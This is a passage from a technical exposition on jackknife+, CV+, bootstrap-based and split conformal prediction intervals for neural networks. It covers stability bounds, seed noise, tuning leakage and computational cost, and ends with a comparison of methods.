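The proof starts with an ideal interval that cannot be computed, in which the model for each training point i is trained on all the other points, including the new one. The full model is then the model that omits the new point, so all n + 1 errors come from models built in the same way. These errors are exchangeable, and the rank argument gives the target coverage. The actual leave-one-out model for point i differs from the ideal one only because it is not trained on the new point. Stability therefore implies that, on average, at most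 a fraction ν of the residuals differ from their ideal values by more than ε.

A bound on the average still allows bad cases, but by Markov's inequality, the chance that a fraction √ν or more of the residuals differ by more than ε is at most √ν. Allowing for a fraction √ν of wrong residuals shifts the quantile and lowers the guaranteed coverage by another √ν, for a total loss of 2√ν. Comparing the jackknife+ interval with the jackknife interval in the same way gives the jackknife+ bound, which is lower by a further 2√ν.

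Users who do not widen their intervals also need to assume that the outcome has a bounded density at each input. If the density never exceeds c, the ordinary jackknife loses at most another 2εc of coverage and the jackknife+ at most another 4εc. For normal noise with standard deviation σ and ε = 0.05σ, these limits are about 4 and 8 percentage points.

Intervals from training residuals need both out-of-sample and in-sample stability. If both hold, widening these intervals by 2ε at each end gives coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν. For a model that overfits, however, in-sample stability would require an ε so large that the widening would make up most of the interval's width.

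#### Nearest neighbours as an example

A nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the average outcome of the K training points closest to the new input, illustrates the bounds. Removing a training point changes the prediction only if that point is one of the K, which has probability K/n by exchangeability. The method therefore has out-of-sample stability with ε = 0 and ν = K/n, whatever the distribution of the data. It has no comparable in-sample stability, because every training point is its own nearest neighbour.

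With K = 5 and n = 2,000, ν is 0.0025 and √ν is 0.05. For a 90% target, the jackknife then covers at least 90% − 10% = 80%. The jackknife+ bound is 90% − 20% = 70%, which is weaker than the 80% it guarantees without assuming stability.

| Training points (K = 5) | ν | Jackknife bound | Jackknife+ bound from stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0025 | 80% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 0.000625 | 85% | 80% |
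| 50,000 | 0.0001 | 88% | 86% |
| 200,000 | 0.000025 | 89% | 88% |

At a 90% target, stability improves the jackknife+ guarantee only when ν is below 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600. The square root makes the bounds weak for moderate ν, so actual coverage can be much closer to the target than they suggest. The bounds are mainly useful for showing that stability matters for coverage. The jackknife intervals still cover even when the nearest-neighbour predictions are poor, because poor predictions produce large residuals and therefore wide intervals.

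### Large samples with many features

Steinberger and Leeb (2018), in *Conditional predictive inference for high-dimensional stable algorithms*, reached a similar conclusion about the jackknife in a different way. They compared the distribution of the residuals with that of the full model's error on new points, given the training set. If the two distributions are close, any interval built from quantiles of the residuals has nearly the right coverage for that training set. Their version is asymmetric and uses n instead of n + 1.

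Their measure of stability is the average change in the prediction at a new input when one point is removed, scaled by the height of the noise density and capped at 1. Barber and colleagues consider it essentially equivalent to out-of-sample stability. If this measure goes to zero as n grows and the model's error stays bounded, the jackknife's coverage converges to the target. The result applies even when the data are too few for accurate estimation, because the model does not have to approach the true average outcome. Under this theory, a procedure may trade accuracy for stability and still give reliable intervals.

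The main case is linear regression in which the number of features grows in proportion to n. *Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables* (2016), an earlier paper by the same two statisticians, had already shown that the coverage converges to the target even when the number of features grows. The 2018 paper proves stability for ordinary least squares and for James-Stein estimators, which shrink the least-squares coefficients towards zero, as long as the ratio of features to training points approaches a limit below 1. The true relationship can even be moderately nonlinear. Some standard resampling methods fail in this setting because they depend on recovering the distribution of the noise. Leave-one-out residuals avoid this problem by estimating the distribution of the prediction error directly.

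These results are stronger than those of Barber and colleagues in that they concern individual training sets and also exclude coverage far above the target. However, they require noise that is independent of the features, which rules out data where some kinds of input have noisier outcomes than others. They are also informative mainly for very large n. The 2018 paper gives a bound for finite samples, but with 2,000 training points and normal noise, it allows the coverage to differ from the target by about 60 percentage points on average, even with perfect stability and no model error. Barber and colleagues' bounds need no condition on the noise and can be useful at that sample size, as the nearest-neighbour example shows.

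### Least squares when features equal points

The linear regression simulation in which intervals from training residuals had zero coverage also shows how the jackknife can fail with a standard method. Barber and colleagues fixed the training set at 100 points and the target coverage at 90%, then raised the number of features from 5 to 200 in steps of 5. They ran 50 trials at each step, with 100 test points per trial. The features were independent normal variables, and the outcome was a linear function of them plus noise. The variance of the linear part was ten times that of the noise. When several sets of coefficients fitted the data equally well, they used the set with the smallest sum of squares.

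When there were clearly fewer features than training points, the jackknife and the jackknife+ both covered about 90% of outcomes, and their intervals were nearly the same width. At 100 features, the jackknife's coverage fell to about 50%, and it stayed well below the target when the number of features was slightly above 100. The jackknife+ stayed at 90% coverage throughout, with intervals only slightly wider. The minmax covered more than 90% at every number of features.

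Least squares is unstable at 100 features because there are barely enough data to determine the coefficients. Small changes in the training set can change the coefficients greatly, so the full model and the leave-one-out models make very different predictions at the same input. The jackknife+ accounts for these differences and still achieved the full 90% coverage, although its worst-case guarantee at this setting is only 80%.

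With 200 features, far more than the number of training points, the regression still fitted every training point exactly, yet the jackknife's coverage returned to about 90%. Barber and colleagues connect this to findings that least squares with the smallest coefficients becomes stable again once there are many more features than points. A model can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still be stable out of sample. This matters for neural networks, which often have more weights than training points, but a linear regression cannot show which side of the unstable region a given network falls on.

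### Are trained networks stable?

Mathematicians have proved stability for fairly simple procedures, such as nearest neighbours and ridge regression. They also have results for stochastic gradient descent, a common way of training networks by adjusting the weights in small steps on randomly chosen examples. But Luo and Barber (2024) write in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* that many complex modern algorithms are unstable in practice, or too complicated to prove stable. A user can make a procedure more stable by averaging models trained on random subsets of the data, though this loses some accuracy if the subsets are small.

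The evidence from networks is indirect. For the small networks that Barber and colleagues trained on crime rates, blog comments and the use of medical services, the jackknife and the jackknife+ both covered very close to 90% of the test outcomes, and their intervals had very similar widths. These results are averages over 20 random samples of 200 training points from each data set. If removing one point had often changed the predictions by much, the jackknife+ intervals should have been noticeably wider. These networks therefore seem to have been stable enough for the jackknife to work, but the experiment did not measure ε or ν, and it is weak evidence about larger networks or other training methods.

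It would be useful to test a network's stability before relying on the jackknife. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, studied whether this is possible when the tester can run the training procedure on any data but cannot analyse how it works. They required that, for every procedure and data distribution, the test wrongly certify an unstable procedure at most, say, 10% of the time. Their definition of stability uses the same random seed for both training runs, so it excludes changes that a new seed alone can cause.

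The most obvious test splits the data into separate sets of n points. On each set, the tester trains once with all n points and once with n − 1, then checks whether the two predictions at a new input differ by more than ε. If this happens on few enough sets, the tester certifies the procedure as stable. But a jackknife user normally wants to train on all the available data, which leaves only one set of n points for the test.

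In that case, the chance of certifying even a perfectly stable procedure is at most 0.1/(1 − ν), or about 11% for ν = 0.1. A test that ignored the data and certified at random 10% of the time would do almost as well. Kim and Barber proved that no other valid test can exceed this limit, even by resampling the data or simulating new data sets.

The reason is that rare events can cause instability. Someone could alter a perfectly stable procedure so that its models become erratic whenever the training data contain one particular outcome value, such as 3.7182, and alter the distribution so that this value appears in slightly more than 10% of data sets of size n. The altered procedure is unstable at ν = 0.1, but almost 90% of the time, the tester's data do not contain the value, and the tester cannot distinguish the altered case from the original. The tester could try other values but has no way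 to guess the right one among infinitely many. A test that rarely certifies the altered procedure must therefore rarely certify the original. Knowing that the procedure always produces simple models, such as linear functions, does not help, because the difficulty lies in how the procedure chooses a model.

The test becomes possible with more data, but it needs a lot. For ν = 0.1 and an error rate of 10%, it takes 22 separate data sets of size n to be certain of certifying a perfectly stable procedure. For ν = 0.0025, the value in the nearest-neighbour example, it takes 920. With n = 2,000, that would be 1.84 million labelled points and 1,840 training runs.

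Luo and Barber extended the result to data with finitely many possible values, such as yes-or-no outcomes, and to testers with limited computing power. They found that with limited data, exhaustive search is essentially the only test that is always valid, and it is feasible only when there are few possible values. Even with unlimited data, a tester with only enough computing power for 100 training runs on n points has at most about a 13% chance of certifying a perfectly stable procedure at ν = 0.0025.

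These results concern certificates that hold for every possible procedure, so a user can still compare the predictions of the full network and the leave-one-out networks at many new inputs. Large differences are a good reason to distrust the plain jackknife. Small ones are encouraging, but they cannot rule out a rare kind of training set on which the procedure would behave badly. The jackknife+ guarantee of 1 − 2α holds in either case, so a user who cannot establish stability loses only the assurance of coverage near 1 − α.

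A weaker property may be easier to test. The proof for the jackknife requires only that the leave-one-out predictions on the actual training data change little when the new point is added to the training set. All the data except that point are already available, so a test would not have to consider other training sets. Kim and Barber call this property "data-conditional stability" and left open whether it can be tested more successfully. In 2024, Luo and Barber still listed this question as a direction for future work, along with tests for procedures that are only partly a black box, such as a simple regression on features built by a complex method.

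## Retraining a network once per training point: randomness, tuning and cost

Most users train a network by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random weights and goes through the training points in small random batches. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the starting weights and the batch order. Two runs on the same data with different seeds therefore end with different weights and predictions.

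A leave-one-out network can then differ from the full network for two reasons. Write μ̂(x; D, ξ) for the prediction after training on data D with seed ξ, and m(x; D) for its average over seeds. If D₋ᵢ is the data without point i, then

μ̂(x; D₋ᵢ, ξᵢ) − μ̂(x; D, ξ) = [m(x; D₋ᵢ) − m(x; D)] + seed noise

The bracket is the effect of removing the point. Seed noise is the rest, and it would remain if no point had been removed.

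### One point against one seed

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared the two effects in image classifiers small enough to retrain without each training point. One data set had 150 handwritten digits and the other had 500 small photographs. They trained ten networks on all the points and ten without each point, and saved the last five versions of each network. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they tested whether the removal changed the loss on the test image by more than the runs varied anyway. A p-value near zero means a clear effect, and researchers usually treat values above 0.05 as indistinguishable from noise. The averages for a two-layer network were:

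| Training data | Different starting weights | Same starting weights, different batch orders |
|---|---|---|
| 150 digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 photographs | 0.692 | 0.487 |

Only the digits with shared starting weights showed a clear effect on average. The effect disappeared in a larger model, a vision transformer, where the average p-value for the digits rose to 0.786 even though all runs had the same starting weights. The test also treats the 2,500 differences between the 50 saved networks trained with a point and the 50 trained without it as independent, although each set of 50 comes from only ten runs. The true p-values, including the 0.025, are therefore probably higher.

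*f-INE* (2025) also reports that several standard estimates of a single point's influence change with the seed and the data order. Changing the seed can even have more effect than hundreds of training points. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an error score appeared to fall from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew beyond 2,000 items, but with three new seeds the average stayed at about 0.040 at every size. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) used 75 training seeds to judge methods that remove the effect of some data without full retraining.

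Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) sum up the problem in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* as "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large data set barely changes the distribution of trained networks, so it takes many runs to see the change. This is a serious problem for finding which training point caused a prediction, but it matters much less for a prediction interval, which works best when the leave-one-out networks behave like the full one.

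### How seed noise affects the width

In the plain jackknife, each residual includes the seed noise of one leave-one-out network. The full network's error on a new point includes seed noise of the same typical size, so the residuals still give a reasonable estimate of how large that error tends to be.

The jackknife's coverage bound under stability also holds when every run has its own seed. The proof compares each leave-one-out network with a hypothetical one trained on the same data plus the new point, and these two networks can share a seed. The bound therefore requires only that adding one point rarely changes the prediction much when the seed stays the same.

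The jackknife+ counts seed noise twice, once in the residual Rᵢ and once in the prediction μ̂₋ᵢ(x). But its interval lies around the median of n predictions, where most of the seed noise cancels out, so the interval can be wider than necessary. Suppose outcomes vary around the seed-averaged prediction with standard deviation σ, and seed noise has standard deviation s. If both are normal, seed noise is unrelated from run to run and from input to input, and n is large, a 90% target gives these approximate half-widths:

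Jackknife: 1.645 √(σ² + s²)

Jackknife+: 1.645 √(σ² + 2s²)

| Seed noise s, with σ = 1 | Jackknife half-width | Jackknife coverage | Jackknife+ half-width | Jackknife+ coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 90% | 1.64 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 1.70 | 90% | 1.74 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 90% | 2.01 | 96% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 90% | 2.85 | 99.6% |

A jackknife+ interval much wider than the jackknife interval can therefore come from seed noise rather than sensitivity to individual training points. To tell the two apart, a user can retrain the network on all the training data with a few new seeds and see how much its predictions vary.

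Barber and colleagues found that the two intervals had similar widths, which suggests that seed noise was small. However, they trained their networks with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses the whole training set at every step. Batch order therefore could not vary, so the result is only weak evidence about seed noise under stochastic gradient descent.

Averaging several networks trained with different seeds reduces the seed noise. With five networks per leave-one-out model, the variance of that noise falls to a fifth, but the number of training runs rises fivefold.

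### Seeds in the pairwise proof

The jackknife+ guarantee requires symmetric training, meaning that the order of the data does not affect the trained network. Stochastic gradient descent with a fixed seed is not symmetric, because reordering the data changes which points enter the first batch. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough for conformal prediction, namely that the distribution of the trained network over random seeds does not depend on the order of the data. They say that their other results extend in the same way. In *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, Kim, Xu and Barber (2020) state the same condition for their variant of the jackknife+. Under this condition, coverage is an average over seeds as well as over data.

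The pairwise proof uses a network for every pair of the n + 1 points, trained without either of them. With random training, each pair also has a seed ξᵢⱼ. Points i and j are still tested on the same network, so at most one of them wins the comparison. The limit on the number of strange points follows from counting wins, so it holds whatever the seeds are. The seeds matter only in the last step, which requires every point to be equally likely to be strange. If the seeds are independent draws from one distribution, renaming the points only renames the seeds, so the joint distribution of all the errors stays the same and the guarantee of 1 − 2α holds.

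All runs may also share one set of starting weights, as long as the user chose it without looking at the training data. Fresh batch orders still make the procedure symmetric in distribution, so the guarantee holds for each such choice of weights. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Under the Influence* to compare language models trained with and without a group of texts. The models in each pair shared starting weights but had independent data orders.

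Tying the batch order to the rows of the file, for example by always reading them from top to bottom, violates the condition because no randomness evens out the effect of row order. The new point has no row in the file, so it cannot serve as one of the proof's n + 1 interchangeable points.

Randomly shuffling the file once before the first run solves this, even if all n runs then keep the shuffled order. The shuffle is equivalent to giving each of the n + 1 points an independent random number as part of its data, then training in the order of those numbers. This procedure gives the same network however the file lists the points, so it is symmetric. The new point's number never has to be drawn, because no actual run trains on that point. After the shuffle, all runs can use the same seed. Shuffling does not help if the data drift over time.

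### Starting weights and stopping rules

| Choice | Does the jackknife+ guarantee hold? | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting weights in every run | Yes | Reflects all the variation between runs | Can make jackknife+ intervals wide |
| Shared starting weights | Yes, if chosen without the training data | Less seed noise | Applies only to networks started from these weights |
| Warm start from the full network | No | Needs few training steps | Residuals can be far too small |
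| Number of steps fixed in advance | Yes | Simple and cheap | May train for too long or too briefly |
| Early stopping within each run | Yes | Adapts to the data | Uses some points for validation |

Drawing new starting weights for each leave-one-out network makes sense if the user will occasionally retrain the final network with an arbitrary seed. Sharing one set of starting weights suits a user who will always start from the same weights, such as those of a published pretrained network. For the plain jackknife, the full network's starting weights must be chosen in the same way as the other networks', because the leave-one-out residuals have to represent the full network's errors.

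A cold start trains each leave-one-out network from weights that none of the n points has influenced. A warm start takes the network already trained on all n points and trains it a little longer with one point removed from the data. Nguyen and colleagues mention that some studies of influence compute their reference values this way. A warm start saves a lot of time, but the network has already learned from the omitted point, and the extra training may not remove that point's influence.

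Warm starts work worst for a network that fits its training data perfectly. With squared error, each point's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its residual. The points that remain after the deletion all have residuals of zero, so without a penalty on the weights, further training changes nothing. The omitted point's residual also stays at zero, and the jackknife gives an interval of zero width. Warm starts are safe when the training problem has a single solution that every run reaches, as in ridge regression, but this is rarely guaranteed for networks. Influence functions can also miss the effect of a cold restart, since *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that they can track something other than leave-one-out retraining.

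Early stopping ends training when the error on a set of validation points stops improving. Each leave-one-out run should draw its validation points from its own n − 1 points, or all runs can use a separate set that is not among the n. Stopping a run when its error on the omitted point is smallest would be a serious mistake because it lowers the jackknife's coverage. If a user picked the best of K saved versions this way, and the versions' errors on the omitted point were unrelated but equally large on average, coverage would be about 1 − α^(1/K). For a 90% target, that is 68% with two versions and 21% with ten. Successive versions of a real network share much of their error, so coverage would usually fall less.

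### Tuning, scaling and pretraining

The guarantee applies to the whole procedure that turns data into a network, including the choice of learning rate, network size and input features. If a user tunes these settings on all n points and then reuses them in the leave-one-out runs, each omitted point has influenced the model that predicts it. The new point has not, so the comparison between the two is no longer fair. Repeating the tuning inside every run fixes this. Similarly, a user who trains ten full networks with different seeds and keeps the one with the best validation error must repeat this selection in each leave-one-out run.

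The shortcut does no harm if every run would have chosen the same settings, because the resulting networks are identical. This is more likely with a large data set and a few clearly different settings than with 200 points and hundreds of similar settings. A user can repeat the tuning in, say, 20 of the runs to see whether the choice changes. If it does, the user can tune inside every run or fix the settings using other data. Barber and colleagues avoided the issue by leaving their networks' settings mostly at the software's defaults.

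Data scaling usually leaks much less. It typically subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and one point among many hardly affects either number. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured such leaks in cross-validation on 2,047 data sets, using logistic regression and random forests. Scaling the features before splitting the data changed the AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, by 0.000. For comparison, the median standard deviation of a random forest's AUC across seeds was 0.0027.

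Those results concern average scores in classification, while a prediction interval depends on the largest errors. Suppose a network's outputs are limited to the range of the training outcomes. If the user computes this range from all n points, the network trained without the largest outcome can still predict it. The network could not predict a new outcome above that range, so the residual for the largest outcome may be too small. Recomputing the scaling in every run, without the omitted point, takes almost no time and avoids this risk.

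Pretraining is harder to repeat. If a network was pretrained on unrelated data, every retraining run can start from the same pretrained weights, and the guarantee holds. But if it was pretrained on a large collection of web pages, those pages may have included the training points with their outcomes, and leaving a point out of the later training does not remove its effect on the pretrained weights.

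If the pretrained network has memorised a fraction f of the training points, their leave-one-out residuals are almost zero. Assuming the other residuals are realistic, the jackknife's miss rate on new points rises from α to about α/(1 − f), as long as f is below 1 − α. If half the points are memorised, a 90% interval covers only about 80% of new outcomes. A test set from the same public source can hide the problem, because the network may have memorised that too. Repeating the pretraining without each point would solve the problem, but Sindlinger and colleagues call one retraining per point infeasible for large language models. A more realistic remedy is to use training points collected after the pretraining data, provided the new inputs come from the same distribution as those points.

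### Counting the cost

If there are 50,000 training points and each leave-one-out run takes 10 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), the runs would take 500,000 minutes in total, or about 8,300 GPU-hours. That is almost a year on one GPU, or three and a half days on 100, since the runs do not depend on each other. Tuning over 20 settings inside every run would raise the total to about 167,000 GPU-hours.

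If the number of passes through the data is fixed, each run also takes longer as the data set grows, so the total cost grows with the square of n. The table keeps the same network and the same speed per training point:

| Training points | Time per run | All n runs | Storage for all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.4 seconds | 8 minutes | 20 GB |
| 1,000 | 12 seconds | 3.3 hours | 100 GB |
| 5,000 | 1 minute | 83 hours | 500 GB |
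| 50,000 | 10 minutes | 8,300 hours | 5 TB |

The storage figures are for networks with 25 million weights of 4 bytes each, or 100 MB per network. If the runs change only a small set of added weights, as in the vision transformer that Nguyen and colleagues tested, you can store one copy of the shared network plus each run's added weights. Their model had about 600,000 added weights, so 50,000 versions would take about 120 GB.

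Prediction also becomes slow. For 10,000 test inputs, the jackknife needs 50,000 evaluations for the residuals and 10,000 for the predictions. The jackknife+ needs 50,000 evaluations for every test input, or 500 million in total. One evaluation is fast, but loading 5 TB of networks from a disk that reads 5 GB per second takes about 17 minutes, whether for one input or a large batch.

If the test inputs are known in advance, the user can delete each network after recording its residual and its predictions at all test inputs. For 10,000 inputs, the predictions take about 2 GB, compared with 5 TB for the networks. At a 90% target, the jackknife+ only needs the 5,000 smallest lower values and the 5,000 largest upper values for each input, which take about 0.4 GB. The minmax only needs the residuals and the lowest and highest predictions so far for each input.

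Exact retraining is practical for small networks with up to a few thousand training points, or somewhat more if each run takes only seconds. Barber and colleagues needed 12,000 leave-one-out networks for their experiments with 200 training points. To apply the jackknife+ to averages of 20 models, Kim and colleagues had to limit themselves to 40 training points, which still required 800 models for each sample and setting.

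Exact leave-one-out residuals are also cheap for a large pretrained network if the user keeps all its layers fixed except the last and fits that one by least squares or ridge regression. Barber and colleagues point out that such methods do not require refitting. The residual is

Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)| / (1 − hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the amount by which the prediction at point i rises when its own outcome rises by 1. For a plain mean, hᵢ is 1/n, which gives the factor n/(n − 1) from the four-number example. A similar formula gives the leave-one-out predictions at new inputs, so one fit replaces all n training runs. The result is exact only if the fixed layers never learned from the n training points and the ridge penalty does not depend on their outcomes.

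## Training fewer networks: folds, bootstrap samples and a held-out set

When n training runs require too much computation, the user can leave out many points at a time instead of one. Barber and colleagues extended the jackknife+ in this way and called the result CV+, after cross-validation. It needs K training runs, where K is typically between 5 and 20.

### CV+

1. Divide the n training points into K groups of equal size, called folds.
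2. For each fold, train a network on all the points outside it.
3. For each point i, compute the residual Rᵢ, which is the absolute error at point i of the network trained without i's fold.
4. At the new input x, compute the K predictions and pair each residual with the prediction from the same network.
5. Sort the n lower values and the n upper values, and read off the ends of the interval at the same ranks as for the jackknife+.

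If μ̂₋S(i) is the network trained without the fold that contains point i, the interval runs

from q⁻{μ̂₋S(i)(x) − Rᵢ} to q⁺{μ̂₋S(i)(x) + Rᵢ}

With K = n, every fold contains a single point and CV+ becomes the jackknife+. Here is an example with nine points in three folds:

| Fold | Residuals | Prediction at x | Lower values | Upper values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.8, 1.4 | 9.6 | 9.3, 8.8, 8.2 | 9.9, 10.4, 11.0 |
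| B | 0.5, 1.0, 1.9 | 10.2 | 9.7, 9.2, 8.3 | 10.7, 11.2, 12.1 |
| C | 0.6, 1.1, 3.2 | 10.4 | 9.8, 9.3, 7.2 | 11.0, 11.5, 13.6 |

For an 80% target, the 2nd smallest lower value and the 8th smallest upper value give the interval [8.2, 12.1].

In the earlier example with 50,000 points and 10 minutes per run, the jackknife+ took about 8,300 GPU-hours and 5 TB of storage. CV+ with ten folds needs about 1.5 GPU-hours and 1 GB, because it trains only ten networks, each on 90% of the data for about 9 minutes. For 10,000 test inputs, the number of network evaluations falls from 500 million to 150,000.

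An older version uses the same residuals but centres the interval on a network trained on all the data. Like the plain jackknife, it has no general coverage guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that its coverage is zero with the even-or-odd procedure described earlier when n and n/K are both odd.

### The guarantee for CV+

With exchangeable data and symmetric training, the coverage of CV+ is at least

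1 − 2α − 2(1 − α) · min{ (1 − 1/K)/(n/K + 1), (1 − K/n)/(K + 1) }

For n = 1,000, K = 10 and α = 0.1, the first fraction is 0.9/101, or about 0.009, and the second is 0.99/11 = 0.09. The bound uses the smaller fraction. Multiplying it by 2 × 0.9 gives 0.016, so the guaranteed coverage is 0.80 − 0.016, or about 0.784. This is the bound in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook. The original bound from Barber and colleagues is slightly weaker, at 0.782. To guarantee 90% coverage with the same n and K, the user would need to set α to about 0.041.

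Swapping K and n/K leaves the bound unchanged, so 10 folds of 100 points have the same guarantee as 100 folds of 10. The bound is weakest when K is near √n. With 1,000 points, it falls to 75.8% for 25 or 40 folds and returns to 80% for 1,000 folds. It is never more than 2/√n below 1 − 2α.

The two fractions come from different proofs. The first proof treats each fold as a small test set for the network trained without it. Among the errors in that fold and the new point's own error, the share at least as large as the new point's is its p-value. The same network produces all these errors and trained on none of the points, so the p-value is at most t with probability at most t. CV+ can miss only if the average of the K p-values is close to α or lower.

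Averaging the p-values can double the error rate. Suppose there are two folds, the first p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second is 0.2 minus the first when the first is below 0.2 and equal to the first otherwise. The second p-value is then also uniform, but the average is exactly 0.1 in 20% of cases, whereas a valid p-value is 0.1 or less in at most 10%. The first fraction in the bound appears because the new point is counted K times in total across the K p-values but only once in the CV+ ranks.

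This proof does not require symmetric training, so the guarantee based on the first fraction still holds if a user trains on the points in file order. That fraction is the smaller one whenever K is below √n. For networks, CV+ with few folds therefore relies less on symmetric training than the jackknife+ does.

The second proof extends the tournament behind the jackknife+ guarantee. It adds imaginary points to the new point to make a full fold, then compares points from different folds using a network trained without either fold. The proof requires symmetric training and data that could be part of a longer exchangeable sequence. Independent draws always meet this condition on the data.

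### Cross-conformal prediction

Cross-conformal prediction with K folds uses the same networks and residuals as CV+. It applies the counting rule from the leave-one-out form to the n small intervals μ̂₋S(i)(x) ± Rᵢ.

The cross-conformal prediction set lies inside the CV+ interval and can have gaps. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the two methods often give the same result in practice. Cross-conformal prediction works with any score, including scores for labels. Like the jackknife+ interval, the CV+ interval contains the median prediction when α is at most 1/2.

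The coverage bound for CV+ also holds for cross-conformal prediction, still with the factor of 2. Barber and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for the method when *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) described it as lacking a provable one. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) points out that the negative results for the jackknife+ also apply to cross-conformal prediction.

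### What smaller training sets do to the width

Each CV+ network trains on fewer points than a leave-one-out network, so its errors are usually somewhat larger. For a rough idea of the effect, suppose that a network's squared model error is inversely proportional to the number of training points. Suppose also that with all n points, model error and noise each make up half of the expected squared error. If the network trains on a fraction f of the data, the interval's width grows by a factor of √(1/2 + 1/(2f)):

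| Design | Share of data used for training | Extra width |
|---|---|---|
| 20 folds | 95% | 1.3% |
| 10 folds | 90% | 2.7% |
| 5 folds | 80% | 6.1% |
| Half the data held out | 50% | 22% |

Going from 10 folds to 20 doubles the number of runs but narrows the interval by less than 2%. The calculation leaves out disagreement between the networks, which CV+ counts twice, just as the jackknife+ counts seed noise twice. Networks from ten folds can disagree more than leave-one-out networks because any two of them share only eight ninths of their training points, rather than all but one. CV+ intervals can therefore be wider than the table suggests.

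### Reusing an ensemble

Some users already train many networks and average their predictions. In bagging, a common version of this, each network trains on a bootstrap sample of m points drawn at random with replacement from the n training points. When m equals n, as it often does, some points appear several times in a sample and about 37% do not appear.

The jackknife+-after-bootstrap of Kim and colleagues uses these missing points:

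1. Draw B bootstrap samples and train one network on each.
2. For each point i, average only the networks whose samples do not contain i. This average serves as the leave-one-out model for point i.
3. Compute the residual Rᵢ of this average at point i.
4. At a new input, compute the same n averages and combine them with their residuals as in the jackknife+.

With 100 networks and m = n, each leave-one-out model averages about 37 of the networks. The n models differ only in which networks they include, so the method needs no training beyond the ensemble. Applying the ordinary jackknife+ to such an ensemble would take B × n training runs.

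If B is too small, some points will be in every sample and have no leave-one-out model. With 1,000 training points, this happens to about 10 points on average if there are 10 networks, and to about 0.1 if there are 20. Drawing smaller samples also helps, because each sample then omits more points.

The guarantee is again 1 − 2α, but the theorem requires the user to draw B at random, because the proof must treat the new point like any training point. A fixed B would prevent this, since all B samples omit the new point, while the number that omit a given training point is random and usually smaller.

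Kim and colleagues restore the symmetry by imagining a larger number of samples, B̃, drawn from all n + 1 points. Only the samples that omit the new point can exist in reality, and their number has a binomial distribution:

B ~ Binomial(B̃, (1 − 1/(n + 1))ᵐ)

The user therefore draws B from this distribution before training. With n = m = 1,000, setting B̃ to 272 gives about 100 networks on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. Kim and colleagues do not expect fixing B instead to matter much for large ensembles, and they give a stability condition under which any B works.

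A 2020 test of the method used 40 training points, a 90% coverage target and ten random splits of each of the three data sets that Barber and colleagues had used. With m = n, these settings require about 55 networks on average, instead of the 800 that the ordinary jackknife+ requires. Both methods had coverage near 90%, and neither had consistently narrower intervals. Averaging networks gave narrower intervals than using single networks only on some data sets and for some values of m.

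The jackknife+-after-bootstrap suits users who will report the ensemble's prediction. Its residuals come from averages of many networks, so they may understate a single network's error.

### Holding out a calibration set

Split conformal prediction trains only one network:

1. Set aside m of the n points as a calibration set.
2. Train the network on the other n − m points.
3. Compute its absolute errors on the calibration points.
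4. Use the ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest error as the margin on either side of every new prediction.

With a held-out set, one network produces all the errors, and it trains on neither the calibration points nor the test point. The simple rank argument therefore applies exactly, so coverage is at least 1 − α for exchangeable data. Training need not be symmetric, and the user can tune the network freely on the n − m training points, as long as neither training nor tuning uses the calibration points.

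The drawback is that each point can be used for training or calibration, but not both. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) notes that using only some of the data for calibration makes the intervals wider than necessary. The network also has fewer points to learn from. In Barber and colleagues' least-squares simulation with 100 points, split conformal prediction trained on 50, so its intervals were widest near 50 features instead of 100, though they still covered 90% of outcomes throughout.

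When the calibration set is small, the margin also depends heavily on which points the set contains. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* suggests that 1,000 calibration points are often enough. For a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 points and 3 with 100.

Two shortcuts undermine the guarantee. The first is trying several random splits and keeping the narrowest interval, which will tend to be too narrow. The second is calibrating first and then retraining on all n points, which has the same problem as the plain jackknife because the errors come from a different network than the predictions.

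Full conformal prediction avoids holding out data by adding the new point to the training set. Since that point's outcome is unknown, the user has to retrain the network for every candidate outcome at every new input. With 10,000 test inputs and 100 candidates for each, this takes a million training runs. The coverage guarantee is 1 − α, but if the network can fit any n + 1 points perfectly, every candidate gives zero errors and the interval is infinite. *Approximating full conformal prediction* (2026) proves a coverage guarantee of 1 − 2α for a corrected approximation, the same as for the jackknife+.

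### Comparisons on networks

Barber and colleagues' 2020 experiments with 200 training points compared six methods in all. The table describes the general pattern across their neural networks, ridge regressions and random forests:

| Method | Training runs | Points per run | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training residuals | 1 | 200 | Below 90% in some settings | Too narrow in those settings |
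| Jackknife | 201 | 199 or 200 | Very close to 90% | Usually narrower than jackknife+ |
| Jackknife+ | 200 | 199 | Very close to 90% | Very similar to jackknife |
| CV+ with 10 folds | 10 | 180 | Close to 90% | Usually wider than jackknife+ |
| Split conformal | 1 | 100 | Close to 90% | Usually wider than CV+ |
| Jackknife-minmax | 200 | 199 | Generally above 90% | Wider than necessary |

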